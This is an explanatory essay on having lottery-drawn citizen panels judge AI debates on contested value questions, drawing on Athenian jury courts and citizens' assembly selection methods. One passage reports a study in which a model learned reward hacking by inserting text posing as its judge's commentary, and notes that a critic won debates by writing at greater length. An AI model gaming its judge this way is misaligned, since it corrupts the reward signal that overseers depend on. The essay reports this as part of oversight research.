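# Citizen panels chosen by lot as judges of AI debates on contested values

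## What does it mean for citizens chosen by lot to judge an AI debate?

In AI safety, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which argued better. Researchers proposed it as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Most experiments have used questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, where a good judge is one who picks the right answer. A contested value question is one on which informed people still disagree because they weigh values differently. It may have no right answer, so someone has to decide whose judgment counts. One option is to have a panel judge the debate, with its members chosen as they are for citizens' assemblies. Organisers of these assemblies select members by lottery, known as sortition, and constrain the lottery so that the panel matches the population in age,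 sex, region, education and similar traits.

### How a debate works

The procedure goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. In its simplest form it has five steps.

1. Both AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each system towards whatever wins.

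"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no further objection, Bali wins. The debaters don't need to list every consideration, because a strong debater picks the most damaging objection available. If that one fails, the judge has some reason to think the others would fail too.

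Debate is meant for tasks that people can't supervise unaided. For easy tasks, a person can show the machine what to do. For harder ones, a person who could never do the task can still recognise success (Irving and colleagues mention a simulated robot doing a backflip). For still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but the accusation might itself be false, so the first AI should get to reply, and so on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) classes debate as "scalable oversight", its term for the problem of rewarding good behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it for themselves. Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy and training should produce it. A mathematical analogy supports the approach. A judge limited to quick checks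 can verify a single submitted answer for the class of problems called NP, but the same judge watching two perfect debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be much larger. As Irving and colleagues make clear, this is only an analogy, because people are not algorithms and no real debater plays perfectly.

The evidence for debate was mixed for years but has recently improved. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for an assigned answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. Short debates failed to make judges more accurate in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but without a hidden text it did not consistently beat letting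 the judge answer alone. Most of that work tested finished models, and results from using debate in training are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model's votes as the reward. When the solver worked alone, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes ("reward hacking"), for example by inserting commentary posing as the judge's own, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic arguing against it, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6, closing about 45 percent of the gap to training on the real answer key, and held up through many more steps of training. The critic needed a word limit because without one it won almost every debate by writing at greater length. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky,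 Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of models on code and logic puzzles. Debate beat consultancy in the three where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said.

All of these experiments used questions with known correct answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ for tasks involving value judgments, because judges find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no objective truth to check against. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell point out that debate is most useful where no other source of truth exists, which is also where nobody can measure whether it produced the correct answer.

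### An AI tutor and a confidence

Suppose a company runs an AI tutor for secondary schools. During a chemistry session, a 15-year-old confides that he has been using cannabis with friends. One AI debater argues that the tutor should tell his parents, and the other argues that it should keep his confidence.

Much of what the debaters argue about will be factual. How much does cannabis harm a 15-year-old who uses it as often as he describes? When parents find out this way, do teenagers use less or just hide it better? Would students stop confiding in the tutor once word got round, and would they then confide in anyone else? How often would the tutor mistake a joke, or a story about someone else, for a confession? What does the law require where the family lives? These questions have answers, even if nobody has established all of them, and debate could work on them much as its inventors hoped,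 because a debater who exaggerates a risk faces an opponent with a strong incentive to expose it.

Even if all of that were settled, a disagreement would probably remain. Two neighbours could accept the same figures and still differ over how much privacy a 15-year-old can claim, whether parents have a right to know or only an interest in knowing, and whether it is worse to betray a confidence that turns out to be harmless or to keep one that turns out badly. In practice, questions of fact and value overlap. "Serious risk", for example, combines a probability with a view about which probabilities matter. Irving and Askell think that no one can cleanly separate facts from values when building machine-learning models, and the same is true of a debate transcript. An approximate division of labour may still be useful. The forum post *what an ai citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes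 one, arguing that assemblies are very well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident.

The example also exposes a gap in the theory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what someone would have to show in order to argue that debate training produces a safe system. One of its four main claims is that good performance in debate implies that the system is mostly honest. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle the tutor question. Both debaters could be honest throughout, one stressing the boy's trust and the other his parents' responsibility, and the claim that lies are hard to defend would favour neither of them. The verdict would then depend partly on the arguments and partly on how much weight the judge already gave to each value, so it matters a good deal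 who the judge is.

### What would make a verdict a good one

People who call a verdict on the tutor "good" could mean quite different things by it.

Calling a panel's verdict right could mean that it matches an answer that holds independently of what the panel or anyone else thinks. Someone who believes that teenagers have a moral right to confidentiality will say that a panel voting for disclosure got it wrong, however carefully it listened. Irving and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they ask whether debate could talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". This standard is hard to use because nobody has a set of correct answers to check verdicts against. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran AI debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions. They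 had to give up on measuring judge accuracy and instead measured persuasion, by recording which debaters won.

A verdict could also be good because it matches informed public judgment, meaning what the whole population would conclude if it could learn about the question and think it over. Irving and Askell discuss a similar idea, mainly for a single person. They consider defining alignment by the answer someone would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. (Philosophers call the end point reflective equilibrium.) They expected people to go on disagreeing even in that ideal state. Informed public judgment on the tutor may therefore be split, say 60 to 40, and a good panel could reproduce that split. Unlike correctness, this match can be partly tested. Organisers could draw two panels independently, show them the same debate and compare the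 results. Large differences would suggest that at least one panel did not match informed public judgment. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, since one slanted briefing could mislead both panels in the same direction.

On a third view, how the panel reached its verdict matters most. If everyone had a fair chance of serving, both sides got a proper hearing and nobody rigged the materials, the losers have reason to accept the result even if they still think it mistaken. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that researchers on organisations have long measured the perceived fairness of a procedure separately from the fairness of its outcome. In their experiment, 746 people tried three ways of helping to set an AI safety budget: joining the discussion, sending an AI agent to speak for them, or giving their views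 to a single AI model that decided alone. Most people preferred joining in. Sending an agent closed 82 percent of the gap in rated fairness between the single model and joining in, but only 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction. This fits the idea that finding a process fair differs somewhat from being content with it, but one experiment with budgets is thin support for any general claim, and the participants were not judging debates.

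The choice between these standards changes who should sit on the panel. If the aim is correctness, the developer should look for the best judges of moral argument, even if they all turn out to be retired magistrates. Irving and Askell imagine "superjudges", identified or trained in much the same way that psychologists found amateur forecasters who beat many professionals. If the aim is informed public judgment, a panel of magistrates would be a serious problem, because the panel is meant to represent the public and magistrates may weigh parental authority differently from other people. If the aim is a fair procedure, resemblance to the population is one consideration among several, and an equal chance of selection, or a vote to appoint the judges, might serve as well. The standards can also conflict over a single decision. For example, screening out people who fall for weak arguments might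 make a panel more often correct but less like the public.

### What the verdict is for

A developer could use the panel's verdict as a training signal for one answer. Kenton and colleagues had their judge model vote eight times on each debate and used each side's share of the votes as its reward, so six votes out of eight earned the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If 58 members of a panel of 100 favoured keeping the boy's confidence, the debaters would receive 0.58 and 0.42. Averaging smooths out a noisy judge in mathematics, but the panel's split records a real disagreement. Rewarding the debaters by vote share would push the model only gently either way, while a winner-takes-all reward would push it hard and discard the minority's view. Training also takes far more debates than any panel could read, so the developer would have to train the tutor mostly on the judgements of what Irving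 and colleagues call a reward predictor, a second model that learns to imitate the human judges.

The verdict could instead set a general rule. The panel might decide that the tutor keeps confidences unless a student's life seems to be in danger, and the developer would write this into the principles on which it trains the model. Anthropic did something similar without debates when it drew on input from about 1,000 people to write a constitution of 75 principles for a model (*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026). A rule applies one careful verdict to every later conversation, along with any mistake in it. The two-sided format also suits rules less well, because the best rule may be one that neither debater proposed. Irving and Askell suggest that an AI facing a question on which people disagree might look for an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. A tutor that tells students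 at the outset what it will and won't pass on might come close to that, but a panel choosing between "tell" and "don't tell" could miss this option.

The verdict could also be advice, which the developer is free to reject. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Advice can include reasons, conditions and dissents, which a number between 0 and 1 cannot, but it gives the panel the least power of these uses.

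### From lottery to verdict

Much of the procedure has already been designed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a hypothetical British assembly on the risks of AI persuasion. Its 100 citizens would match the population on geography, age, gender, education and home ownership. They would meet for six full days and four evenings, 60 hours in all, and hear from experts and interested groups before deliberating. With AI debaters added, the process would work roughly as follows.

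1. The developer, or better an independent body, fixes the question and announces in advance what use it will make of the verdict.
2. Organisers invite people at random and draw the panel from those who accept, by stratified random selection. A plain lottery among volunteers would tend to produce an older and more educated panel, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains.
3. The panel learns the factual background, including which facts are still in dispute.
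4. Two AI systems debate the question in front of the panel, under a word limit.
5. The panellists vote, and the organisers publish the split with the transcript.
6. The developer turns the result into a reward, a rule or a response to advice.

Oregon has run a similar process with human advocates. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel of citizens studied a ballot measure, heard from advocates and experts, deliberated and wrote a statement for voters. For AI debates, Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one judge. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, later proposed "debate-by-jury", but warned that a jury whose members share a bias can make an error worse. Both proposals aimed for judges who are harder to fool, not judges who resemble the public, and it is far from obvious that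 one panel can be both. When Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed AI debates about detective puzzles to 369 online participants, rhetorical tricks such as padding and jargon moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

Repeated searches up to December 2026 found no published experiment in which a panel drawn by lot judged AI debates on values. Each of the closest studies lacks part of this design. Snohomish County chose its panel by lot but had no AI debaters. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had groups of people judge AI debates, but on questions of scientific and technological fact. Their 2025 debates concerned values, but an AI model judged them. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 judges from university debate teams scored debates for qualities such as how clear and focused the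 appeals to values were. They were not asked which side should win, and university debaters are not a representative sample of the public.

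## What can Athenian jury courts tell us about lay judges of argument?

For much of the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens settled lawsuits by having two opponents argue in front of several hundred ordinary men, who then voted without guidance from a professional judge. Many of the questions they decided were about values as well as facts. Lanni (2026) explains in *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* that Athenian laws were often vague and precedent was not binding, so jurors had to decide what counted as acceptable conduct.

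One of her examples is the case of Epicrates, who fell in love with an enslaved boy and offered to buy freedom for him, his brother and his father. The owner, Athenogenes, proposed selling him the three slaves along with the perfume shop they ran. Epicrates agreed, barely listening as Athenogenes read out the contract, and found that he had taken on the father's considerable debts. Athenian law made any voluntary agreement binding. As with the AI tutor, the facts alone don't settle whether the jury should punish a seller who exploited an infatuated buyer or leave a careless buyer with his bargain.

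### A day in court

*The Athenian Constitution* has the fullest description of the Athenian jury courts, and often gives the reason for a rule. It dates from the 320s BC and is attributed to Aristotle, but may have been written by one of his students.

Each year Athens drew a pool of 6,000 men by lot, probably from volunteers. They had to be citizens over 30 who owed the state nothing and had kept their civil rights. They swore to vote according to the laws, to use their own sense of justice where no law applied, and to hear both sides equally. The oath included a curse on any juror who broke it, but because the ballot was secret, other people could rarely tell who had.

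Any of the 6,000 could turn up on a court day. Officials drew jurors separately from each of Athens's ten citizen tribes. They used a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots for the men's name tickets and a tube that released black and white dice one at a time. A white die admitted a row of five men and a black one sent the row home, so to get 40 jurors from 100 tickets the officials would load 8 white dice and 12 black. Each man chosen then drew a letter that assigned him to a court, and carried a staff in that court's colour so he would stand out if he slipped into another. The presiding magistrates also got their courts by lot that day.

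All this was meant to prevent tampering. Aristotle explains that nobody could gather jurors of his choice into a particular court, and that even the man who hung up the tickets was chosen by lot, so that no permanent ticket-hanger could rig the draw. Athenians had reason to worry, because fifth-century jurors had queued until the benches were full, and Aristotle names Anytus, later one of Socrates's accusers, as the first man to bribe a jury. Aristotle never mentions making the jury resemble the city. In *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, Owen and Smith (2018) also treat the Athenian lot as a defence against faction. Athens is therefore better evidence that a lottery protects judges from capture than that it makes them representative.

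Private cases usually went to 201 jurors and public ones to 501, with as many as 2,501 for important political trials. Bribing hundreds of men is expensive, and it is even harder when nobody knows who they will be until the morning of the trial. Large numbers can also make a verdict more reliable, provided the jurors don't all make the same mistake.

Athenian courts timed speeches with water clocks so that neither side could win by talking longest. In a suit over more than 5,000 drachmas, each litigant had ten gallons of water for his main speech and three for his reply. Litigants in smaller suits got less. The attendant stopped the flow while the clerk read out a law or an affidavit, so evidence did not use up speaking time. When the penalty might be death or exile, the two sides shared a measured day equally.

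The jurors heckled freely during the speeches but voted as soon as they ended, without formal discussion. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that most lawgivers take care to stop jurors from conferring. He gives no reason there, but one effect was that an eloquent juror had little chance to lead the rest. Each juror held two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem for the prosecutor and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He covered the stems with his hand, dropped the ballot he wanted to count into a bronze urn and put the other into a wooden one, so anyone who had bribed or threatened him could not check how he had voted. He received his pay token only when he voted, so nobody could collect the money and abstain.

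### The trial of Socrates

In 399 BC Meletus, supported by Anytus and Lycon, prosecuted Socrates for impiety and for corrupting the young. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates is surprised by how close the vote on his guilt was, and says a shift of thirty votes would have freed him. On a jury of 500, that implies a vote of 280 to 220, with about 56 percent for conviction, because thirty switched votes would have produced a tie and a tie meant acquittal.

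The law fixed no penalty for this offence, so each side proposed one and the jurors voted again to choose between them. This would normally push both sides towards moderation, because an extreme demand makes the opponent's look reasonable. Meletus asked for death. Socrates first suggested free meals at public expense, an honour given to Olympic victors, and then offered a fine of thirty minas, which Plato and other friends would guarantee. The jury chose death. Diogenes Laertius, writing some six centuries later, reports that the majority grew by eighty votes. If he is right, at least eighty men voted to execute someone they had just voted to acquit, which is hard to explain except as a reaction to how Socrates had spoken to them.

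### How well did the jurors judge?

Plato thought Athenian juries judged badly. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates predicts that his trial would be like that of a doctor prosecuted by a pastry cook before a jury of children. The cook would remind them of the doctor's bitter medicines and his own sweets, and the doctor could say nothing they would appreciate. In the *Apology*, Socrates complains that one day is too short for a capital case. The *Laws* objects to silent juries that hide their opinions, and more strongly to juries that roar like a theatre audience. Aristophanes mocked the jurors' love of power in his comedy *Wasps*, where an old man addicted to jury service boasts that powerful men beg and grovel before him, while his son insists that the politicians who arrange his pay are using him.

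Aristotle's defence, in the *Politics*, is that many ordinary people may judge better together than a few excellent ones, just as a dinner to which many contribute can be better than one provided by a single person. Different listeners notice different parts of a poem, and together they notice the whole. He adds that a diner is a better judge of a feast than the cook. This second argument especially suits questions of value, because people who live under a rule know things about it that its designers may not. But Aristotle did not think that every crowd judges well, and in the *Rhetoric* he compares arousing a juror's anger or pity to bending a ruler before measuring with it. Pooling judgments helps when jurors notice different things, but much less when the same speech has swayed all their emotions in the same way.

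Modern historians can't count how often Athenian juries were wrong, because most surviving speeches give only one side, the outcome is seldom known, and even the vote counts that speakers report may be unreliable. So they have mostly argued about what the courts did for the city. Mogens Hansen, who estimated that Athens needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors on each of 175 to 225 days a year, saw the courts as a check on the popular assembly. Cammack (2013) argues instead that they were the most distinctively democratic institution in Athens. *Rethinking Athenian Democracy* (2015) presents both readings and adds a reason for Cammack's, which is that elites found the courts harder to manipulate because only litigants and elected advocates could speak. Josiah Ober argued in *Mass and Elite in Democratic Athens* that rich, educated speakers had to win over ordinary citizens on the citizens' own terms.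 His later *Democracy and Knowledge* attributes some of the city's success to institutions that pooled what its citizens knew. That is encouraging, but it concerns Athens as a whole and doesn't show how well juries judged.

The courts also had faults that good judgment by the jurors could not fix. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not serve, though verdicts affected them too. A panel of adults judging the tutor would likewise contain no 15-year-olds. Jury pay stayed at three obols a day while a day's wage rose from six obols to between nine and fifteen, and ancient writers describe the jurors as mostly poor and elderly. That may not be accurate, but nobody adjusted the draw for age or wealth. Lanni thinks men came mainly for the satisfaction of judging the powerful and having a say on public norms. Unlike other officials, jurors never had to account for their decisions, although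 bystanders might berate them on the way out. Cammack notes that verdicts could not be appealed.

Money also mattered, because litigants were expected to speak for themselves but could pay a professional to write a speech for them to learn by heart. Lysias, one of the best speechwriters, was a resident foreigner and could not have sat on a jury. *On the Benefits and Costs of Legal Expertise* (Fleck and Hanssen, 2011) describes a trade-off in which legal experts make detailed laws workable but can also use their knowledge to skew decisions for private gain. Fleck and Hanssen argue that Athens, unlike most modern societies, did not accept that risk, but the speechwriters show that it could not keep expertise out altogether.

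### The Kovner and Sutherland jury

Alex Kovner, a writer on sortition, and Keith Sutherland, a political theorist, want to revive the Athenian pattern for making laws. Sutherland summarises their scheme in *The Democratic Diarchy* (2019). Elected parties would draft bills and argue for them. A large jury drawn by lot for that one decision would hear the advocates, vote and disband. Kovner's "superminority" rule limits how many bills the jury considers. In a legislature of 200, for example, any 40 members could put forward a bill, so the jury would choose among at most five.

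Their case rests partly on the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason mainly to persuade others and to assess what others tell them, and so are poor critics of their own ideas. They conclude that advocates should produce the arguments and someone else should judge them. Kovner adds in an October 2020 post that the judges, like trial jurors, should not have to justify their decision.

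Sutherland also argues that a random sample represents the public only through its combined votes, so a juror who persuades others makes the result depend on who happened to be in the room. *The Jury's Still Out* (2013) makes the same case for a silent jury of about 300. It argues that legislation has no "right" answer and that the verdict should show what most citizens would think after considering the question, which is very close to informed public judgment. Commenting on the draft paper *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, Sutherland asked for 5,001 jurors on a question as close as Brexit, and for experiments to check whether parallel juries reach the same result. Kovner would let jurors talk in small groups, perhaps fifty groups of ten, as long as each could vote as they liked. The two men have not settled the empirical question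 of whether discussion helps.

Critics have mostly objected to the advocates. Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator who favours lawmaking by several separate bodies drawn by lot, replied to Sutherland that parties would outsource the drafting to lobbyists. He added that jurors would favour bills from the party they had voted for, so the organisers should hide who wrote each one. Yoram Gat, who moderates a blog on sortition, objects in the discussion of the draft paper that whoever writes the menu of options holds much of the power, and that experts should not design rules that bind the jurors. *Sortition can do it all* (2023) suggests that a body drawn by lot could write its own rules for moderating debate. *What Should Sortition Actually Be Used For?* (2026) would keep the single-use jury but let anyone make proposals.

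Sutherland's historical precedent is also shaky, and the ordinary Athenian courts are a safer one. His model is the nomothetai, fourth-century panels that decided on new laws after hearing speakers the assembly had elected. Sutherland acknowledges that the classicist Mirko Canevaro disputes the standard reading of the evidence about these panels, and that it is uncertain whether the Athenians chose them by lot.

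Gat's objection applies more strongly to AI debate. A developer that writes the question and trains both debaters has more control over the options than any Athenian politician did, and a panel that can only vote cannot take that control back.

### What would carry over to AI debaters

Equal speaking time is the Athenian rule that transfers most easily to AI debates. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues put on their AI critic served the same purpose as the water clock. It might also be worth copying the practice of stopping the clock for evidence, by exempting from the word limit any passages that a debater quotes from an agreed set of documents.

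The vote on penalties suggests a way to avoid the crude choice between "tell the parents" and "don't tell". After an opening vote, each debater could propose a complete rule for the tutor, with exceptions and safeguards, and the panel would choose between them. A debater that wanted to win would have good reason to propose a rule that wavering panellists could accept.

The secret ballot would shield panellists from the developer and from angry neighbours, though a bare count makes for thin advice.

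Drawing the judges at the last minute would protect an AI debate less fully than it protected an Athenian trial. An AI debater is unlikely to bribe the panellists, but it could tailor its case to them if it had their names and histories. The organisers can prevent that by withholding those details, but a system trained on thousands of human verdicts will still have learned a great deal about what people in general find persuasive.

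The largest difference is how much more skilled the speakers could be than their judges. Athenian jurors served for a year at a time and could hear many cases, so they had some chance to learn the speechwriters' tricks, and even the best speechwriters, such as Demosthenes, had only human skill. Two AI debaters could both argue far better than anyone on the panel. AI debate is fairer than Athens in one respect, since a developer can give both sides the same model and neither wins by hiring a better writer. But debate relies on each side exposing the other's falsehoods, and an appeal to pity for the boy or his parents need not contain any. The opponent may only be able to answer it with an equally skilful appeal, and some values may make for better speeches than others.

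A modest effect of this kind could decide a close case. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, and Socrates would have been acquitted if 6 percent of the jurors had switched sides. A developer should therefore be slow to act on a 56 percent verdict. It could send the question to a second panel, which Athens never allowed, and give that panel fresh debates with the speaking order reversed.

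## How is a representative panel drawn?

Like the Athenian courts, citizens' assemblies rely on volunteers, because organisers can't force anyone to give up several weekends. Organisers try to correct for this self-selection with a two-stage lottery. They invite thousands of people at random, and those who say yes form a pool. A computer then draws the panel from it within quotas, which set a minimum and a maximum number of seats for each group.

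### From 30,000 letters to 108 people

In 2019 six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK to consider how Britain should reach net zero emissions. The assembly began sending out 30,000 letters that November. Its report, *The path to net zero*, describes the selection process. Four fifths of the letters went to random addresses across the country, and the rest to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Anyone aged 16 or over at those addresses could volunteer, and 1,748 did, a response rate of 5.8 percent, which is normal for Britain. A computer then picked 110 of them, at most one per household, so the average volunteer had about a 6 percent chance. At the same rates, a panel of 100 would take about 27,000 letters and 1,600 volunteers.

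The quotas covered age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change. The organisers took the target for climate concern from a national opinion poll. The panel that turned up had 108 people, who compared with the population as follows.

| Group | UK population | Assembly members |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 29.4% | 26.9% |
| Highest education band | 27.2% | 29.6% |
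| Ethnic minority | 13% | 16.7% |
| Very concerned about climate change | 52% | 49.1% |
| Not very concerned | 9% | 14.8% |
| Not at all concerned | 5% | 2.8% |

The organisers intended some of these gaps. They used five of the 110 seats to add people from very small groups and from groups likely to drop out, including people with little concern about climate change.

How organisers invite people depends on what lists a country has. Britain has no population register, so organisers write to addresses. German municipalities keep their own registers, so organisers there must pick towns first and then people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) explains why the standard survey method for picking towns does not suit assemblies. Small choices in how people are invited also affect their chances of selection. For its assembly on biodiversity loss, Ireland asked 20,000 households to nominate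 one adult each, so someone living with four other adults had a smaller chance than someone living alone.

### Why volunteers can't all have the same chance

Suppose 1,600 people volunteer for 100 seats, and half of them have degrees, compared with 27 percent of the population. A plain lottery would give everyone a 6.25 percent chance and seat about 50 graduates. A quota of 27 graduates cuts each graduate's chance to 3.4 percent and raises everyone else's to 9.1 percent. The organisers have to give volunteers unequal chances to get a panel that looks like the public.

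With one quota, the organisers could hold a separate lottery for each group. With seven it is harder, because each person counts towards all seven. Suppose a panel of two must have one woman, one man, one graduate and one non-graduate. Ann and Beth are graduates and Cara is not. Dan is a graduate and Ed is not. Only three pairs fit: Ann and Ed, Beth and Ed, or Cara and Dan. With two seats for five people, an equal chance would be 40 percent, but no lottery over these three pairs can give everyone that. If the organisers pick one person at random and then look for a partner who fits, Ann and Beth each have a 30 percent chance. If they give each pair a one-in-three chance, the lowest chance rises to 33 percent, and no lottery can raise it further. Ed gets 67 percent, because he is the only man without a degree.

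Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, apply the same idea to pools of hundreds or thousands. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection for anyone in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. There are too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then adds the panel that would improve that lottery most, and repeats until no new panel helps. The last step is to draw one panel from the finished lottery.

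LEXIMIN was tested on data from ten real assemblies with 20 to 170 members and compared with LEGACY, an older program that fills seats one at a time and tries to avoid breaking a quota later. In nine of the ten, LEGACY left some volunteers with almost no chance of being selected. The largest pool had 1,727 people for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 percent. The lowest chance any volunteer in that pool had was 2.6 percent under LEXIMIN and at most 0.03 percent under LEGACY. In the median assembly, 46 percent of the pool had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. The people with very low chances under LEGACY mostly had several traits that were common in the pool.

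Flanigan and colleagues also helped to run a public draw for an assembly in Michigan. They turned the lottery into a list of 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines picked the three digits of the winning panel's number. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that her chance of being selected was 4.7 percent. An AI developer with a stake in the verdict would do well to copy this method, because outsiders would not have to take its word that the draw was fair.

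De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, examined LEXIMIN's own weaknesses using data from 86 real lotteries. LEXIMIN chooses among rather few possible panels and makes some volunteers almost certain to be chosen. In theory, people can also push their own chances close to 100 percent by lying about their traits. De Azevedo and Gölz then dropped one quota at a time and checked how often the panels still met it by chance. For many traits, LEXIMIN's panels never did. This is the most worrying result for disputes about values, because no organiser can set a quota for every trait that might matter. A good lottery should therefore allow the remaining traits to be represented by chance.

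De Azevedo and Gölz propose giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. This is equivalent to drawing names from a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw passes. Their program, MAXENTROPY, achieved this for 78 of the 86 lotteries. However, it makes individuals' chances less equal than LEXIMIN does. Across the 47 lotteries on which they compared fairness, the lowest individual chance averaged 3.4 percent, against 8 percent under LEXIMIN. A slower version aims for LEXIMIN's individual chances but is otherwise as random as possible. It looks like the best choice for a panel on values, if it finishes in time.

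### What quotas cannot fix

About 94 percent of Climate Assembly UK's letters produced no volunteer. A quota for graduates ensures the right number of graduates, but only from among those who volunteered to spend their weekends discussing climate policy. People who accept probably have more interest in the subject, more free time and more trust in whoever is asking. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, gives this as a reason to doubt that quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool.

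The effect could be large enough to change a verdict. Suppose half the public distrusts AI companies, and 3 percent of them accept an invitation to judge the AI tutor, compared with 9 percent of everyone else. Only a quarter of the pool will be distrustful. If distrust is spread evenly across ages, regions and levels of education, the usual quotas won't correct the imbalance. Now suppose 70 percent of the distrustful want the tutor to keep the boy's confidence, and 45 percent of the others do. The public would favour confidentiality by 57.5 percent, but the panel by only about 51. These figures are invented, and organisers rarely have real ones, because people who ignore the letter don't fill in the questionnaire either.

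Organisers can remove some practical reasons for refusing. Climate Assembly UK paid members £150 a weekend and covered travel, food, a hotel, childcare and the cost of bringing a carer. Such support won't do much to persuade someone who thinks the exercise is a sham.

Recruiting door to door may reach people who throw letters away. According to the Irish Citizens' Assembly's *Red C Methodology Document*, interviewers recruited 99 members and 99 substitutes in 2016 by visiting homes in assigned areas. Ireland later switched to letters, partly to make selection more random and to spread members more evenly across the country. Interviewers can persuade reluctant people to take part, but they can also break the selection rules. In early 2018 the assembly's staff found that seven replacement members had been recruited without following the rules for random selection, which cast doubt on several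 close votes.

Quotas on attitudes deal with the problem most directly. Climate Assembly UK's quota on climate concern stopped keen environmentalists from taking most of the places, and Scotland's Climate Assembly also balanced its 106 members on climate attitudes, according to the Scottish Government. Even so, the UK assembly had only three members who were "not at all" concerned, when a proportional share would have been five, though it had plenty who were "not very" concerned. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the suspicion that the people least sympathetic to the organisers' purpose are the hardest to recruit.

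### When panellists drop out

A balanced panel can lose its balance if people drop out before it meets. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) looked at dropouts from 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in insecure housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. Many of them were probably less able to cope with a sick child or a last-minute shift at work.

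Most organisers keep alternates in reserve. Some choose a complete second panel the same way as the first, and others add seats for the groups they expect to lose. Neither method takes much account of combinations of traits. An Irish Citizens' Assembly that resumed online in October 2020 ran short of substitutes with the right combinations, and had to telephone people from a market-research panel of nearly 5,000 adults.

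Assos and colleagues use records of past assemblies to estimate how likely each panellist is to drop out. Their program simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. When the estimates were correct, a reserve half the size of the panel worked as well as being able to call on the whole pool. When they replayed the actual dropouts from three American assemblies, the estimates were accurate for only one. In the other two, a simpler version that treated everyone as equally likely to drop out did best. Both versions usually did better than copying the original quotas, so planning for combinations of traits seems worthwhile even without good predictions.

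This method picks its alternates without a lottery, which defeats part of the purpose of sortition. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, instead draw a panel that should stay balanced after dropouts, even if the dropout predictions are somewhat wrong. The organisers set a lowest and a highest chance of selection for each volunteer. Keeping these chances nearly equal can leave the panel further from its quotas. In data from six Australian assemblies, going from nearly equal chances to no limits reduced the worst expected miss on any quota by 30 to 80 percent of that quota's size, or three to eight people for a group with a maximum of ten seats.

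Climate Assembly UK had 108 members at its first weekend and 103 at its last. A panel that heard one AI debate in a day might avoid much of this dropout. It would only need to replace people who failed to show up, which it could do with alternates waiting in the building.

### Whom should the panel resemble?

The organisers must also decide which population to sample. For the AI tutor, the easiest choice is its users, because the company already has a list of them and could invite them cheaply. But the company would control the list, and the list would leave out families who rejected the tutor, perhaps because they feared it would report on their children.

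Another answer is the residents of one country. The Irish assembly on biodiversity loss was open to any adult living in the country, including non-citizens and people not on the electoral register, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*. A similar rule would suit a tutor used in one country's schools, since those schools' pupils include the children of non-citizens. Even a minimum age of 16, which Climate Assembly UK used, would leave out the 15-year-old in the example.

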